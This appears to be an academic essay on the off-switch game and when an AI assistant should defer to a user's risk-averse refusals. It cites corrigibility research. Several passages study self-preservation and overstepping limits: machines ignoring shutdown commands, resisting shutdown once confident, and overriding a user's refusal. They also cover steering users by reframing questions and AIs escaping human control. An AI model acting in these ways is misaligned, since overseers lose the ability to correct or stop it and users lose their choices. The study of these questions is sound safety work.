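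Keeping the machine permanently unsure does not solve the problem either. Suppose that only 5% of users have λ = 2.25, but the designer fixes p at 0.5, and each question lowers the payoff by 3. The assistant always asks, which yields an average of 23.6, whereas acting without asking would have yielded 26. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Excessive uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

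### Paying for the answer

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) describe a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. They conclude that a good assistant will sometimes act without being sure, and that whether this counts as deferring to the user is a matter of degree.

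In Overman and Bayati (2025), *The Oversight Game*, the machine repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or check. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the machine learned to ask near the lava and act elsewhere, and the human learned to check near the lava. The simulated human didn't know the machine's goal and corrected it only by choosing a random move that avoided the lava, but this was enough to prevent every accident. However, the simulated human knew which moves were dangerous, and someone overseeing a financial gamble may not.

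A question can be worth more than 8.4 if the answer applies to later decisions. If p is 0.5 and ten similar gambles are coming up, learning the user's λ at the start is worth 60 compared with taking all ten. This assumes that the user's attitude stays the same, so a designer should not apply one answer too widely.

When an assistant makes many decisions, its reason to defer also depends on which answers the user can give. In the off-switch game, the human can refuse only by switching the robot off. Freedman and Gleave show that in a longer game, the robot may have a reason to ignore an instruction to switch off, because it could still propose something better in a later round. The problem disappears if the human can also tell the robot to wait. A user should therefore be able to turn down one gamble without shutting down the assistant, and to shut it down when they want to.

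The offer may also disappear while the user is thinking. If this happens with probability d, deferring is worth 28(1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.5, deferring is still better than acting as long as d is below about 43%. With p = 0.1, the limit is just under 5%. Competition increases d, since another machine may take the offer first. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, examine whether machines that would each defer on their own still do so alongside others.

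### When the assumptions fail

Like the earlier calculation with q, this one depends on the scale used to compare the two possible users. If the assistant uses certainty equivalents, the gain from asking at p = 0.5 falls from 6 to about 2.7, so a question that costs 4 is no longer worth asking. The cost of the question raises the same problem. If it is a fee, the cautious user counts it as a loss and gives it 2.25 times the weight, so the highest fee worth paying at p = 0.5 on the original scale is about 3.7.

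A question that imposes no burden is worth asking on either scale. The user's answer depends only on whether they value the gamble at more or less than zero, and changing the units doesn't affect that. The theorem therefore holds however we compare people, but the exact burden at which the assistant should stop asking depends on the scale.

The human in the game also knows what the action is worth. Real users may know how they feel about losses but not how likely a loss is. The pessimistic user described earlier, for example, refuses a gamble that they would accept if they knew the true odds. The obvious remedy is for the assistant to state the odds when it asks.

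*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows why this information is important. In its example, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. Each version and each kind of code is equally likely.

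| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks without describing the code, the user's best response is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which raises the average to 1.75. So a machine can have a good reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational user. But if the assistant always asks and tells the user which code it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2.

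Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is among the best policies whenever the machine can tell the human everything it has observed. But giving the human only somewhat more information, or letting the machine send slightly longer messages, can make it optimal for the machine to ask less often. A message about a gamble can be short, because the user needs only the amounts and the odds. An assistant would find it harder to convey everything it has found out about a tight flight connection or an unfamiliar investment.

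Finally, Good's theorem requires that finding something out does not itself change the value of the options, which is not always true. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Looking up who the villain is takes no effort, but it spoils the novel and so makes it less worth choosing.

Questions about risk are especially likely to interfere in this way, because loss aversion depends on a reference point. As shown earlier, a user with λ = 2.25 may accept the running gamble once 80 is added to every outcome. An assistant could turn a refusal into an approval by crediting the user with 80 and presenting the choice as one between two possible gains. The theorem assumes that the user's answer reveals a single U, but here U seems to depend on how the question is worded.

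This gives the assistant some control over the answer it gets. A designer could limit that control by fixing the wording of proposals in advance and checking whether users give the same answer to a differently worded version. Neth raises a related concern, that a machine may have an incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Why learning weakens the incentive

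An assistant gains from asking because it doesn't know the answer, so it has less reason to ask once it has learned its user's attitude well. Suppose it starts at p = 0.5 and watches the user's choices elsewhere, which follow the softmax formula. Suppose also that the user's direct answers to proposals are reliable. The gain from asking is then 6.6 after it sees one refusal, 2.4 after two and 0.8 after three.

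The first refusal raises the gain from 6 to 6.6 because it leaves the assistant less sure whether the gamble is worth proposing. If the assistant had seen an acceptance instead, the gain would have fallen to 3.7. Averaged over both possibilities, the gain falls to 4.9. More information can never increase the gain on average, because the assistant already knows part of what the user could have told it.

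Once the assistant is confident about the user's risk attitude, it loses this reason to defer. That is harmless if it has learned the right attitude, because it would then make the same decision as the user, but dangerous if it has learned the wrong one. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as a general obstacle to making machines defer by keeping them uncertain. A capable machine could avoid being shut down, learn as much as possible by observing people, and then act on its conclusions without consulting anyone. A machine that foresees reaching this point may have a reason to resist being shut down even before then.

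The much simpler assistant described earlier, which considered only λ = 1 and λ = 2.25, can run into the first part of this problem. It became almost certain of λ = 1 when the user's true λ was 1.5. This error does no harm in the running gamble, because the user still values that gamble at 12. But if the possible loss is 108 instead of 80, the assistant values the gamble at 16.8 and takes it without asking, while the user values it at −4.8.

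The designer can preserve some of the incentive to defer by having the assistant allow for changes in the user's risk attitude. With the 10% monthly chance of a fresh start described earlier, an assistant that has seen two refusals lowers p from 0.91 to 0.62 after a year without new choices, and the gain from asking rises from 2.4 to 7.4. This also helps the user with λ = 1.5. After a month, the assistant that was almost certain of λ = 1 gives a 5% probability to λ = 2.25, and asking about the gamble with the larger loss is worth about 1.9. If asking costs less than that, the assistant proposes the gamble and the user can refuse it, even though neither of the assistant's two candidate values of λ is correct.

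## Should a machine still defer when it thinks the person's caution is a mistake?

The argument for deferring assumed that the user's refusals are always right. Designers who follow Kwon and colleagues in treating risk-averse choice as a bias would reject that assumption. In their view, a machine that defers lets a cautious user refuse the gamble in the running example and miss something worth having.

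As before, let p be the probability that the user has λ = 2.25 and refuses the gamble. Now let q be the probability that such a refusal is an error, so that the gamble is really worth 28 to the user instead of −12. Then

- acting is worth 28 − 40p(1 − q),
- deferring is worth 28(1 − p), as before,
- doing nothing is worth 0.

Acting beats deferring by p(40q − 12), which is positive when q exceeds 0.3. The two choices have different results only when the user would refuse, so the share of cautious users, p, changes the size of the difference but not its sign.

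With p = 0.5, the designer's view of caution determines the policy:

| Designer's view of caution | q | Acting | Deferring | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference | 0 | 8 | 14 | Defer |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 18 | 14 | Act |
| A mistake | 1 | 28 | 14 | Act |

The user behaves identically in all three cases, so no record of choices can determine q without further assumptions. Even a designer who has no opinion and sets q to 0.5 gets a machine that overrides the user. If that machine assigned probability 1 to the user refusing, it would still value acting at 8 and deferring at 0.

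The threshold is as low as 30% because a mistaken refusal leaves the user 28 worse off, while a correct one leaves them only 12 better off. It is even lower for slightly cautious users. A user with λ = 1.955 values the gamble at −2.6, so a q of about 8% is enough to override them, whereas overriding a user with λ = 3 would take 56%. The threshold also depends on the scale used to compare users, and falls from 30% to 16% if the assistant uses certainty equivalents.

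### Slips

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed for human error in their original paper on the off-switch game. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They note that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, since the car knows what it should do and the toddler probably does not.

For less extreme cases, they use the softmax formula, under which people sometimes give the wrong answer, mostly when little depends on it. With β = 0.05, even if q is 0, the assistant should act on the running gamble without asking when p is below 0.42, ask when p is between 0.42 and 0.84, and drop the gamble when p is above 0.84. If the answers are closer to random, with β = 0.01, asking is best only when p is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

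When the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human approves, π′ is how steeply it rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having the human's answers depend on the action's value. The second is what the machine would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

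Suppose, as in the previous section, that λ follows a bell curve around 1.955 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With β = 0.05, the first term is about 2.8 and the second about 1.2, so Δ, the value of asking, is 1.6. It would be 5.2 if the user never made mistakes. With a standard deviation of 0.1, Δ is about −1.1, and the assistant should drop the gamble without asking. If the machine is certain of the action's value, the variance is zero, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse than deciding alone.

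Softmax errors become rarer as the stakes grow, so they model mistaken caution poorly. Suppose the running gamble is ten times larger, so that the user could gain 1,000 or lose 800. If loss aversion is a bias, this gamble is worth 280 to a user with λ = 2.25, but they judge it at −120 and refuse it more than 99% of the time. As the stakes grow, this mistake forgoes more value and becomes more predictable.

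### Weighing wrong refusals against right ones

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and the softmax formula. They describe the machine's situation with five numbers:

- the probability P that the action is good for the human,
- the average gain G if it is good,
- the average loss L if it is bad,
- the probability a that the human approves a good action,
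- the probability b that the human refuses a bad one.

Acting is worth P·G − (1 − P)·L, and deferring is worth P·a·G − (1 − P)(1 − b)·L. The machine should therefore act without asking when

P(1 − a)G > (1 − P)·b·L,

which means that the gains lost to wrong refusals exceed the losses prevented by right ones. This inequality follows from the proof of their main theorem. The paper's printed corollary gives a different condition, which is an error, since no machine could ever meet it.

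In the running gamble with p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, wrong refusals lose 0.25 × 28 = 7 on average and correct refusals save 0.25 × 12 = 3, so acting is better by 4, as in the table above.

The inequality treats errors as equally likely for large and small gains. If people mostly err when little depends on the answer, as the softmax formula assumes, the inequality overstates the gains lost when they wrongly refuse and understates the losses prevented when they rightly refuse. A machine that relied on it would bypass its user too often.

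Wängberg and colleagues also have to decide what counts as an error. Their examples of human irrationality include Allais's inconsistent preferences and people's inability to process stock-market data within milliseconds. Slow processing clearly causes mistakes, but Buchak defends the Allais preferences as a reasonable attitude to risk. A designer who accepted both examples would set q close to 1 for a risk-weighting user without noticing that philosophers dispute whether such preferences are irrational.

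Even a very low error rate can remove the reason to defer. In Neth's second hotel example, where the value lies between −10 and 90, asking Alice beats booking by only 40.5 to 40 even if her answer is always right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Wrong answers could come from a noisy microphone, but Neth also mentions lies, self-deception and strategic behaviour, which are harder to prevent.

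The tolerable error rate depends heavily on how confident the machine is. When the hotel was worth between −40 and 60, the advantage of asking was 8 instead of 0.5, and by the same reasoning Alice could give the wrong answer up to 31% of the time before Rob should stop asking. The 1.2% figure applies when Rob is already 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel.

Neth's example also shows why listening to a user is different from deferring to them. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would lose nothing by asking Alice first, provided he could still book the hotel if she refused. He would book it whatever she said, because although a refusal would be right about 84% of the time, Alice loses only 5 on average from a hotel she doesn't want and gains 45 from one she does. When q exceeds 0.3, the assistant in the running gamble could likewise ask, but it would go ahead even if the person refused.

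### Learning to disobey

A machine that receives many instructions can learn which ones are mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, and decides whether to obey the latest one. The paper proves that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that the best robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational.

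In one set of simulations, the robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. People who made more errors gained more from its disobedience in the long run, but their orders were also harder to learn from, so the gain took longer to appear.

All this depends on the robot having a correct model of what the human cares about. When the researchers left out features that mattered to the simulated human, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. They recommend giving robots a model that is too complex rather than one that is too simple.

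A machine that assumes the person is risk-neutral has too simple a model of their preferences. If it knows the amounts and the odds and ranks options by expected value, no preference in its model could make refusing the gamble in the running example the right choice, so it must treat every refusal as a mistake. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its estimate of the human's preferences will never follow an order that none of the preferences in its model could justify.

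Adding λ to the model solves this only if the designer treats λ as part of what the user wants rather than as a bias.

Getting the human's error rate wrong can do less harm. A robot that uses no prior and picks the preferences that best fit the human's orders takes the same actions whatever softmax error rate it assumes. For example, the earlier assistant that mistook a risk-neutral user's noisy answers for loss aversion estimated λ at about 1.7, but it would still value the running gamble at 5.6 and take it, as the user would want. The result doesn't extend to robots that use a prior, and Milli and colleagues point out that real people are not truly noisily rational.

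They also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether each one fits its model. If many don't fit, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, a ten-order trial reduced the harm from missing features and had no long-run downside when the model was right. A machine without λ would probably fail this test with a user who kept refusing good bets, and so would continue deferring to that user.

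### Options that the user cannot compare

The economists' and engineers' models above assume that the human has a definite preference and sometimes fails to act on it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* considers people who can't reliably tell apart two options of similar value. The machine learns from a set of the user's past choices and then decides whether to defer. If asking is free, the results are:

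| | Machine is certain of the user's values | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| User never errs | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is always best |
| User sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the uncertainty and the errors |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* predicts that a machine using only its single best estimate will never defer, and none did in 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each. Machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and even rough approximations led to similar decisions. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible person, but not sufficient.

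A user may also have no preference to reveal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options they find incomparable will look irrational to the machine, because they may choose at random and later reverse their choice. Someone who can't say whether a chance of gaining 100 makes up for a chance of losing 80 might approve that gamble on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday.

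If the assistant reads this as carelessness, it may start to discount the user's other answers, even on questions where the user has a firm view. A designer can reduce this risk by letting users answer that they can't decide. The assistant would still need a rule for what to do next, and leaving things as they are seems the natural choice when the user has not agreed to a possible loss.

### Users who lack information

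The pessimistic user described earlier refuses the gamble in the running example because they think the chance of success is 40%, which would make it worth −8. They lack information the assistant has, but their attitude to risk is not unusual and they have made no slip.

Garber and colleagues proved that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make the decision alone without any loss. In the running gamble, neither party meets this condition, because only the assistant knows the odds and only the user knows their own λ. The assistant can fix this by telling the user the odds, which would be easier than the user stating λ.

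Partial information may not help in the same way. In a second example from Garber and colleagues, a computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant has one of two kinds of code, A or B. All combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

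If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the user should approve only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. If the user sees the full number, the assistant should ask only about code B and run code A without asking, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. The better-informed user does better on average but can no longer stop code A on version 1.1, where it does harm.

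In this example, the user makes the same choices whether or not they realize that a question means the assistant has code B, but in other cases realizing this can matter. Garber and colleagues also studied people who draw no conclusions from being asked, and cite experiments suggesting that people often reason this simply when they can't coordinate beforehand. Giving these people more information can sometimes make the average result worse. An assistant should therefore tell the user what it knows rather than expect them to infer it from being asked.

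### Informing the user instead of overriding them

A machine that suspects a mistake can often correct it without taking the decision away from the user. The right response depends on the kind of mistake.

| Reason for refusing | Possible response | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Ask again | The user usually corrects it |
| A wrong belief about the odds | State the odds and the evidence | The user changes their answer if convinced |
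| Aversion to risk | Show what the attitude leads to over many choices | The user may or may not change their answer |

Asking again can correct slips, but the assistant must not repeat the question until the user agrees. With β = 0.05, a user who values the gamble at −12 has a 58% chance of approving at least once if asked twice. Taking the majority of three independent answers is fairer. At p = 0.5 and q = 0, this raises the value of deferring from 9.1 to 10.8, while acting without asking is worth 8. The benefit disappears if users remember their first answer and repeat it, and asking three times takes longer.

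If the assistant states the odds, the pessimist would value the gamble at 28 and approve it, while a loss-averse user with λ = 2.25 would still refuse. Overriding both users would instead impose the gamble on the loss-averse one, who may have good reason to refuse. The assistant should also ask why a user disagrees about the odds. A traveller who thinks a connection is risky may know that the airport is under construction, in which case the assistant's estimate is wrong.

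Information can't correct a risk attitude as directly, because a loss-averse user may already understand the gamble. But it can show them consequences they had not considered. Suppose the user will be offered ten independent gambles like the running example. Taking all ten would gain 280 on average, with about a 17% chance of an overall loss. A user with λ = 2.25 who considers only the total would value the series at about 248, even though they would refuse each gamble on its own.

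A user who changes their mind after seeing this has judged their earlier caution a mistake by their own standards. One who still refuses gives the designer a reason to lower q. Both inferences assume that people's considered choices reflect what they want better than their first reactions do. They also don't settle what to do about a single gamble, or about a user who couldn't afford to lose 800 along the way.

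### Can designers trust the machine's judgement?

Some mistakes remain after the machine has asked again and explained what it knows, and some users can't follow an explanation. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual mode. Obeying the child would be dangerous, and a car with a good model of the child could recognise this. Always deferring also loses value in ordinary cases. If the person's caution really were a mistake, an assistant with p = 0.5 would give up 14 per gamble by respecting it.

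Researchers have disagreed about this for years. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a machine's willingness to disobey is desirable, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a flaw. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still presents obedience and value as a trade-off, and warns that deference weakens if the machine is overconfident or the human is irrational.

The main argument against trusting the machine is that its judgement may be wrong for the same reasons that made an off switch necessary. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a machine whose objective has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of those cases, the faulty machine calculates a large gain from an action that leaves the human 50 worse off. It ignores an instruction to shut down because nothing the human says can change this mistaken calculation, so the human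 loses on average whatever instructions they give.

If a separate component forces the machine to shut down on command, the human can instead gain 0.9 on average. This safeguard also fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the component works. Carey also shows that the trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues can miss a fault. A machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one may predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial and then choose the bad action every time.

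A wrong value of q has a similar effect. Suppose q should be 0.1 but the designer sets it to 0.9. If the user is certain to refuse, the machine calculates that the gamble in the running example is worth 24, when its average value is −8. The refusal can't correct this error, because the machine expects a biased user to refuse. A comment under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a machine convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user begs for chocolate, the machine concludes that they are biased against admitting their plain tastes.

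Neth makes the objection more general. Designers turned to deference because it is hard to write down an objective that captures what people want. If a machine always deferred, they would not need to get that objective exactly right. But if people can give misleading answers, whether the machine defers depends on its prior beliefs about their preferences, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Neth argues that even if failures were rare, a single one could be irreversible, for example if a machine carried out a climate plan that permanently turned the sky orange.

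Making the machine believe that people never err would not be enough because, as Neth points out, it would then understand people badly and perform poorly at many useful tasks. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring when the stakes are high.

Another approach keeps the machine's beliefs accurate but doesn't let them determine whether it defers. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other goal, so that no expected gain could justify ignoring it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities to build an agent that accepts shutdown, and Overman and Bayati note that this approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences. If a designer gave the same priority to a person's refusal of the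 running gamble, the assistant could believe that q is 0.9, say so, and still hold back.

Such a rule is too strict when the user is a toddler in a self-driving car, and with an adult it gives up real gains whenever the caution is a mistake. But a designer can't use the calculation with q to decide whether to accept that loss, because the machine already overrides the user when q is 0.3, and many people who are merely unsure about loss aversion would set q higher than that. A reasonable compromise is to let q reflect slips and false beliefs, which the machine can check with the user, and to leave it at zero for the risk attitude itself unless the user has agreed that their caution is a mistake.

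## Does a cautious machine defer more?

Making a machine cautious and telling it that its user is cautious can lead to opposite decisions. A designer who wants the machine to ask before acting might try the first, since asking looks safer than acting.

Suppose the assistant knows that its user has λ = 1 and therefore wants the running gamble. If the assistant only models the user's attitude, it values the gamble at 28 and takes it. If it applies its own risk function, r(p) = p², to the money, it values the gamble at −15.2 and turns it down, whatever the user wants.

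Caution about money can also stop an assistant from asking the user. If the user is equally likely to have λ = 1 or λ = 2.25, proposing the gamble gives a 30% chance of gaining 100, a 20% chance of losing 80 and a 50% chance of nothing. The assistant with the squared risk function values this at −19.8, so it doesn't propose the gamble, and a user with λ = 1, who would have accepted it, never hears of it.

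A machine can instead be cautious about misjudging its user. It then applies the risk function to its uncertainty about U, the value the user gives the gamble, which is either 28 or −12. The table shows how much each kind of machine gains by asking rather than taking its best alternative.

| Probability that λ = 2.25 | Gain for a risk-neutral machine | Gain for a machine cautious about U |
|---|---|---|
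| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Caution makes asking more attractive when the machine would otherwise act, and less attractive when it would otherwise do nothing. If asking carries a penalty of 3, the risk-neutral machine asks when the probability is between 0.25 and 0.89, while the cautious one asks when it is between about 0.13 and 0.67.

### When the user's answer is always right

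If asking is free and the user never errs, a machine doesn't have to be risk-neutral to defer. As shown earlier, deferring then does at least as well as acting or switching off in every possible case. Decision theorists call this dominance. Any rule that respects dominance allows deferring, including expected utility with a curved utility function, risk-weighted expected utility, and a rule that compares options only by their worst cases. The proof in the off-switch game ends by taking an average, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that step.

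The cases in the argument differ in what the gamble is worth to the user, but the assistant that was cautious about money separates cases by how the gamble turns out. If the user approves the gamble and it fails, asking leads to a loss of 80, while doing nothing leads to 0, so deferring no longer dominates for that assistant.

### Refusing free information

Neth argues that a machine using risk-weighted expected utility may also refuse to learn what its user wants when the user's answers can be wrong, even if learning is free. If the machine's decision rule gives extra weight to bad results, the risk of being misled by a wrong answer counts for more. The argument draws on Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), which shows that gathering more evidence before a decision can be the wrong choice when the gains from good evidence don't make up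 for the risk of misleading evidence.

The hotel example shows how large the effect is. Suppose the hotel is worth exactly 45 to Alice with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. As before, a risk-neutral Rob stops deferring at an ε of about 1.22%. With the squared risk function, booking is worth

−5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5,

and deferring is worth

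−5 + (1 − 0.1ε)² × 5 + (0.9(1 − ε))² × 45.

The two are equal at an ε of about 1.29%. A cautious Rob therefore tolerates slightly more error than a risk-neutral one.

That covers a Rob who has to carry out Alice's answer. If Rob can ask and then decide, caution causes a different problem. At an error rate of 3%, a refusal leaves a 22% chance that Alice would like the hotel. A risk-neutral Rob would book it anyway, so asking does no harm. A cautious Rob would give that 22% a weight of only about 0.05 and obey the refusal. But before asking, cautious Rob values the plan of asking and obeying at 34.3, compared with 35.5 for booking at once, and so has a reason not to ask even though asking carries no penalty.

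The reversal happens because, in Buchak's theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank in the gamble as well as its probability. Before Rob asks, 45 is the normal result, and the 2.7% chance of losing it to a mistaken refusal gets a weight of about 4.8%. After a refusal, 45 is the lucky result and gets little weight. Rob avoids asking so that a later, more timid Rob can't act on the answer. With these numbers, Rob avoids asking at error rates between about 1.3% and 4.9%. Above 4.9%, even the cautious Rob would ignore a refusal, so asking makes no difference.

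Philosophers can treat this as an objection to risk weighting or as a defence of avoiding evidence. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. Either way, avoiding evidence is a defect for a designer who wants a machine to use what its overseer tells it.

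A referee suggested to Neth that designers could choose not to build such machines. Neth replied that many people are sensitive to risk and may want AI agents to share that sensitivity, so giving it up would be a real loss. Much of that loss seems avoidable. An assistant can value each gamble using the user's own risk-weighting function, while still averaging over the functions the user might have. It then has no risk-related reason to avoid asking.

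Even a risk-neutral machine can rationally refuse free information if it thinks it might update its probabilities incorrectly. Neth points out that the theorem on free information assumes the machine is certain it will update correctly, but exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

### When caution works against asking

Deferring replaces some of the action's results, good and bad, with the result of a refusal. If a refusal always leaves the user at 0, the results of deferring are less spread out than those of acting. At the error rate where a risk-neutral machine is indifferent, the two options have the same average result, so a risk-averse machine defers. This explains the small advantage for deferring in the hotel example, and the same reasoning holds for any gain, loss or probabilities.

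Caution can still make the machine drop the action instead of proposing it. Suppose the hotel is worth 5 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1. A risk-neutral Rob would ask as long as Alice errs less than half the time. With the squared risk function, Rob stops asking once her error rate reaches about 25%, because a mistaken approval would be so harmful. Alice then loses a chance at a good hotel, but nothing happens without her consent.

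The more worrying reversal occurs when acting is the safe option. Suppose the assistant can sell a stock at the price its user paid. If the user keeps the stock, it will lose 45 with probability 0.9 or gain 5 with probability 0.1. The user knows which, but answers wrongly at rate ε. Selling is better by 45 or worse by 5, as booking was, so a risk-neutral assistant again stops asking at an error rate of 1.22%. But now only refusing the sale exposes the user to a loss. With the squared risk function, the assistant stops asking at an error rate of about 0.06%, or roughly one wrong answer in 1,600.

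A cautious machine tends to prefer the option with the more certain result. It will defer much more readily about a speculative purchase than about a safety measure that the user might wrongly turn down.

Dislike of unknown odds works in a similar way. Neth notes that it too can lead to refusing information, and that some researchers want AI systems to use ranges of probabilities where evidence is thin. A machine that judges each option by the least favourable probability in its range will be less inclined to defer when the user's reliability is uncertain, and more inclined to when the merit of its own plan is. If Alice's error rate could be anything from 0 to 10%, deferring about the original hotel scores 36.4 and booking scores 40, so the machine books. If her error rate is known to be 2% but the chance of her liking the hotel could be anything from 50% to 90%, deferring scores 22 and booking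 scores 20, so the machine asks.

### Caution that nobody designed

A machine can also behave as if it had an attitude to risk that its designer never gave it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that maximizes its expected total reward with a limited budget. Gains add to the budget and losses reduce it. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero, and it doesn't count any loss beyond what it had left.

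They prove that the same agent can show three attitudes:

- With a large enough budget, it is risk-neutral.
- With a small budget and a long time ahead, it puts survival first and gives up expected reward for safety.
- With a small budget and little time left, it takes risks, because someone else bears most of the loss.

When an assistant with a budget of 20 faces the running gamble, its choice does not depend on the user's λ. In the last round, it counts the possible loss as 20 instead of 80, so it values the gamble at 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52 and accepts. It would give the same value if the possible loss were 8,000. In earlier rounds, an assistant that loses the gamble also loses everything it would have earned later, so it turns the gamble down if those later earnings exceed 130 on average.

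Jarne Ornia and colleagues give an example in which the budget is a user's patience with a chatbot. A moderate answer pleases the user 90% of the time, earning 10 points, and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer pleases the user 95% of the time, also earning 10 points, but otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer has the higher average score, 7 points compared with 4.5. But if the user has only 10 points of patience left and there is one reply to go, the chatbot can lose at most 10 points with either answer, so it chooses the detailed one, which is more likely to please the user.

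Raising the penalty for the worst result doesn't help, because most of that penalty already has no effect on the chatbot's choices. The designer has to reward a harmless alternative instead. This is sure to work only if some available action can't lead to any of the same results. Planning over a longer period can also help, since the chatbot then loses more by stopping.

The researchers gave five language models a similar problem. Each model started with $1 and was told to maximize expected returns. In each round, it could take a sure $1 or flip a coin for $10. With three rounds to play, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose the coin when told to think as long as they needed. They chose the sure dollar when told to answer quickly or when there were ten rounds. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, always took the sure dollar. The researchers present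 this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and all five models are now old. Still, the risky choice came from better calculation, so more capable agents may be more prone to it.

### Making AIs cautious about their own money

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley et al., Forethought, 2026) recommends that AI companies pay their AIs and train them to be risk-averse about those payments. This is meant to protect people if an AI turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI might try to escape human control. If it were risk-neutral about resources and thought it had a 50% chance of success, only an offer of more than half of everything it could seize would dissuade it.

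The proposal's example is an AI with the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its utility can never exceed 1, so even unlimited wealth is worth little more to it than a few hundred dollars. It would choose a 51% chance of being paid $394 over a 50% chance of taking over the world.

An AI this timid would be a poor assistant if it were equally timid with its user's money. Forethought responds by comparing the AI to a hedge fund trader. Traders are mostly risk-averse about their own wealth, but hedge funds want them to take more risk with clients' money, so the funds design salaries and bonuses that reward it. The running gamble shows how this could work for an AI with the utility function above.

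| User's result | Pay of $1 per unit | Pay for a risk-neutral user | Pay for a user with λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 80 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| No change | $80 | $51 | $92 |
| Gains 100 | $180 | $230 | $271 |
| The AI's choice | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

With pay of $1 per unit, the AI's own caution makes it refuse the gamble for every user. The other two schedules make its utility rise in step with the value the user gives each result, so it chooses as that user would. The AI's attitude to its own money is the same in all three columns. But whoever sets the pay still has to estimate the user's λ.

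The pay also has to depend on a result that someone can measure, which is hard for work such as safety research. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the work, or auditing parts of it in depth.

A more basic objection is that the AI may not keep the two attitudes apart. If an AI cares about human welfare and sees money as a way to promote it, caution about money implies caution about welfare. It might then refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. Forethought replies that payment would still secure obedience in many cases, because the AI could use the money to soften a catastrophe. An AI that is 90% sure it could do so would accept roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. But some instructions could multiply a tiny risk by a thousand, and Forethought concedes that the problem isn't completely solved.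 It recommends training such AIs to follow instructions within limits rather than to maximize welfare.

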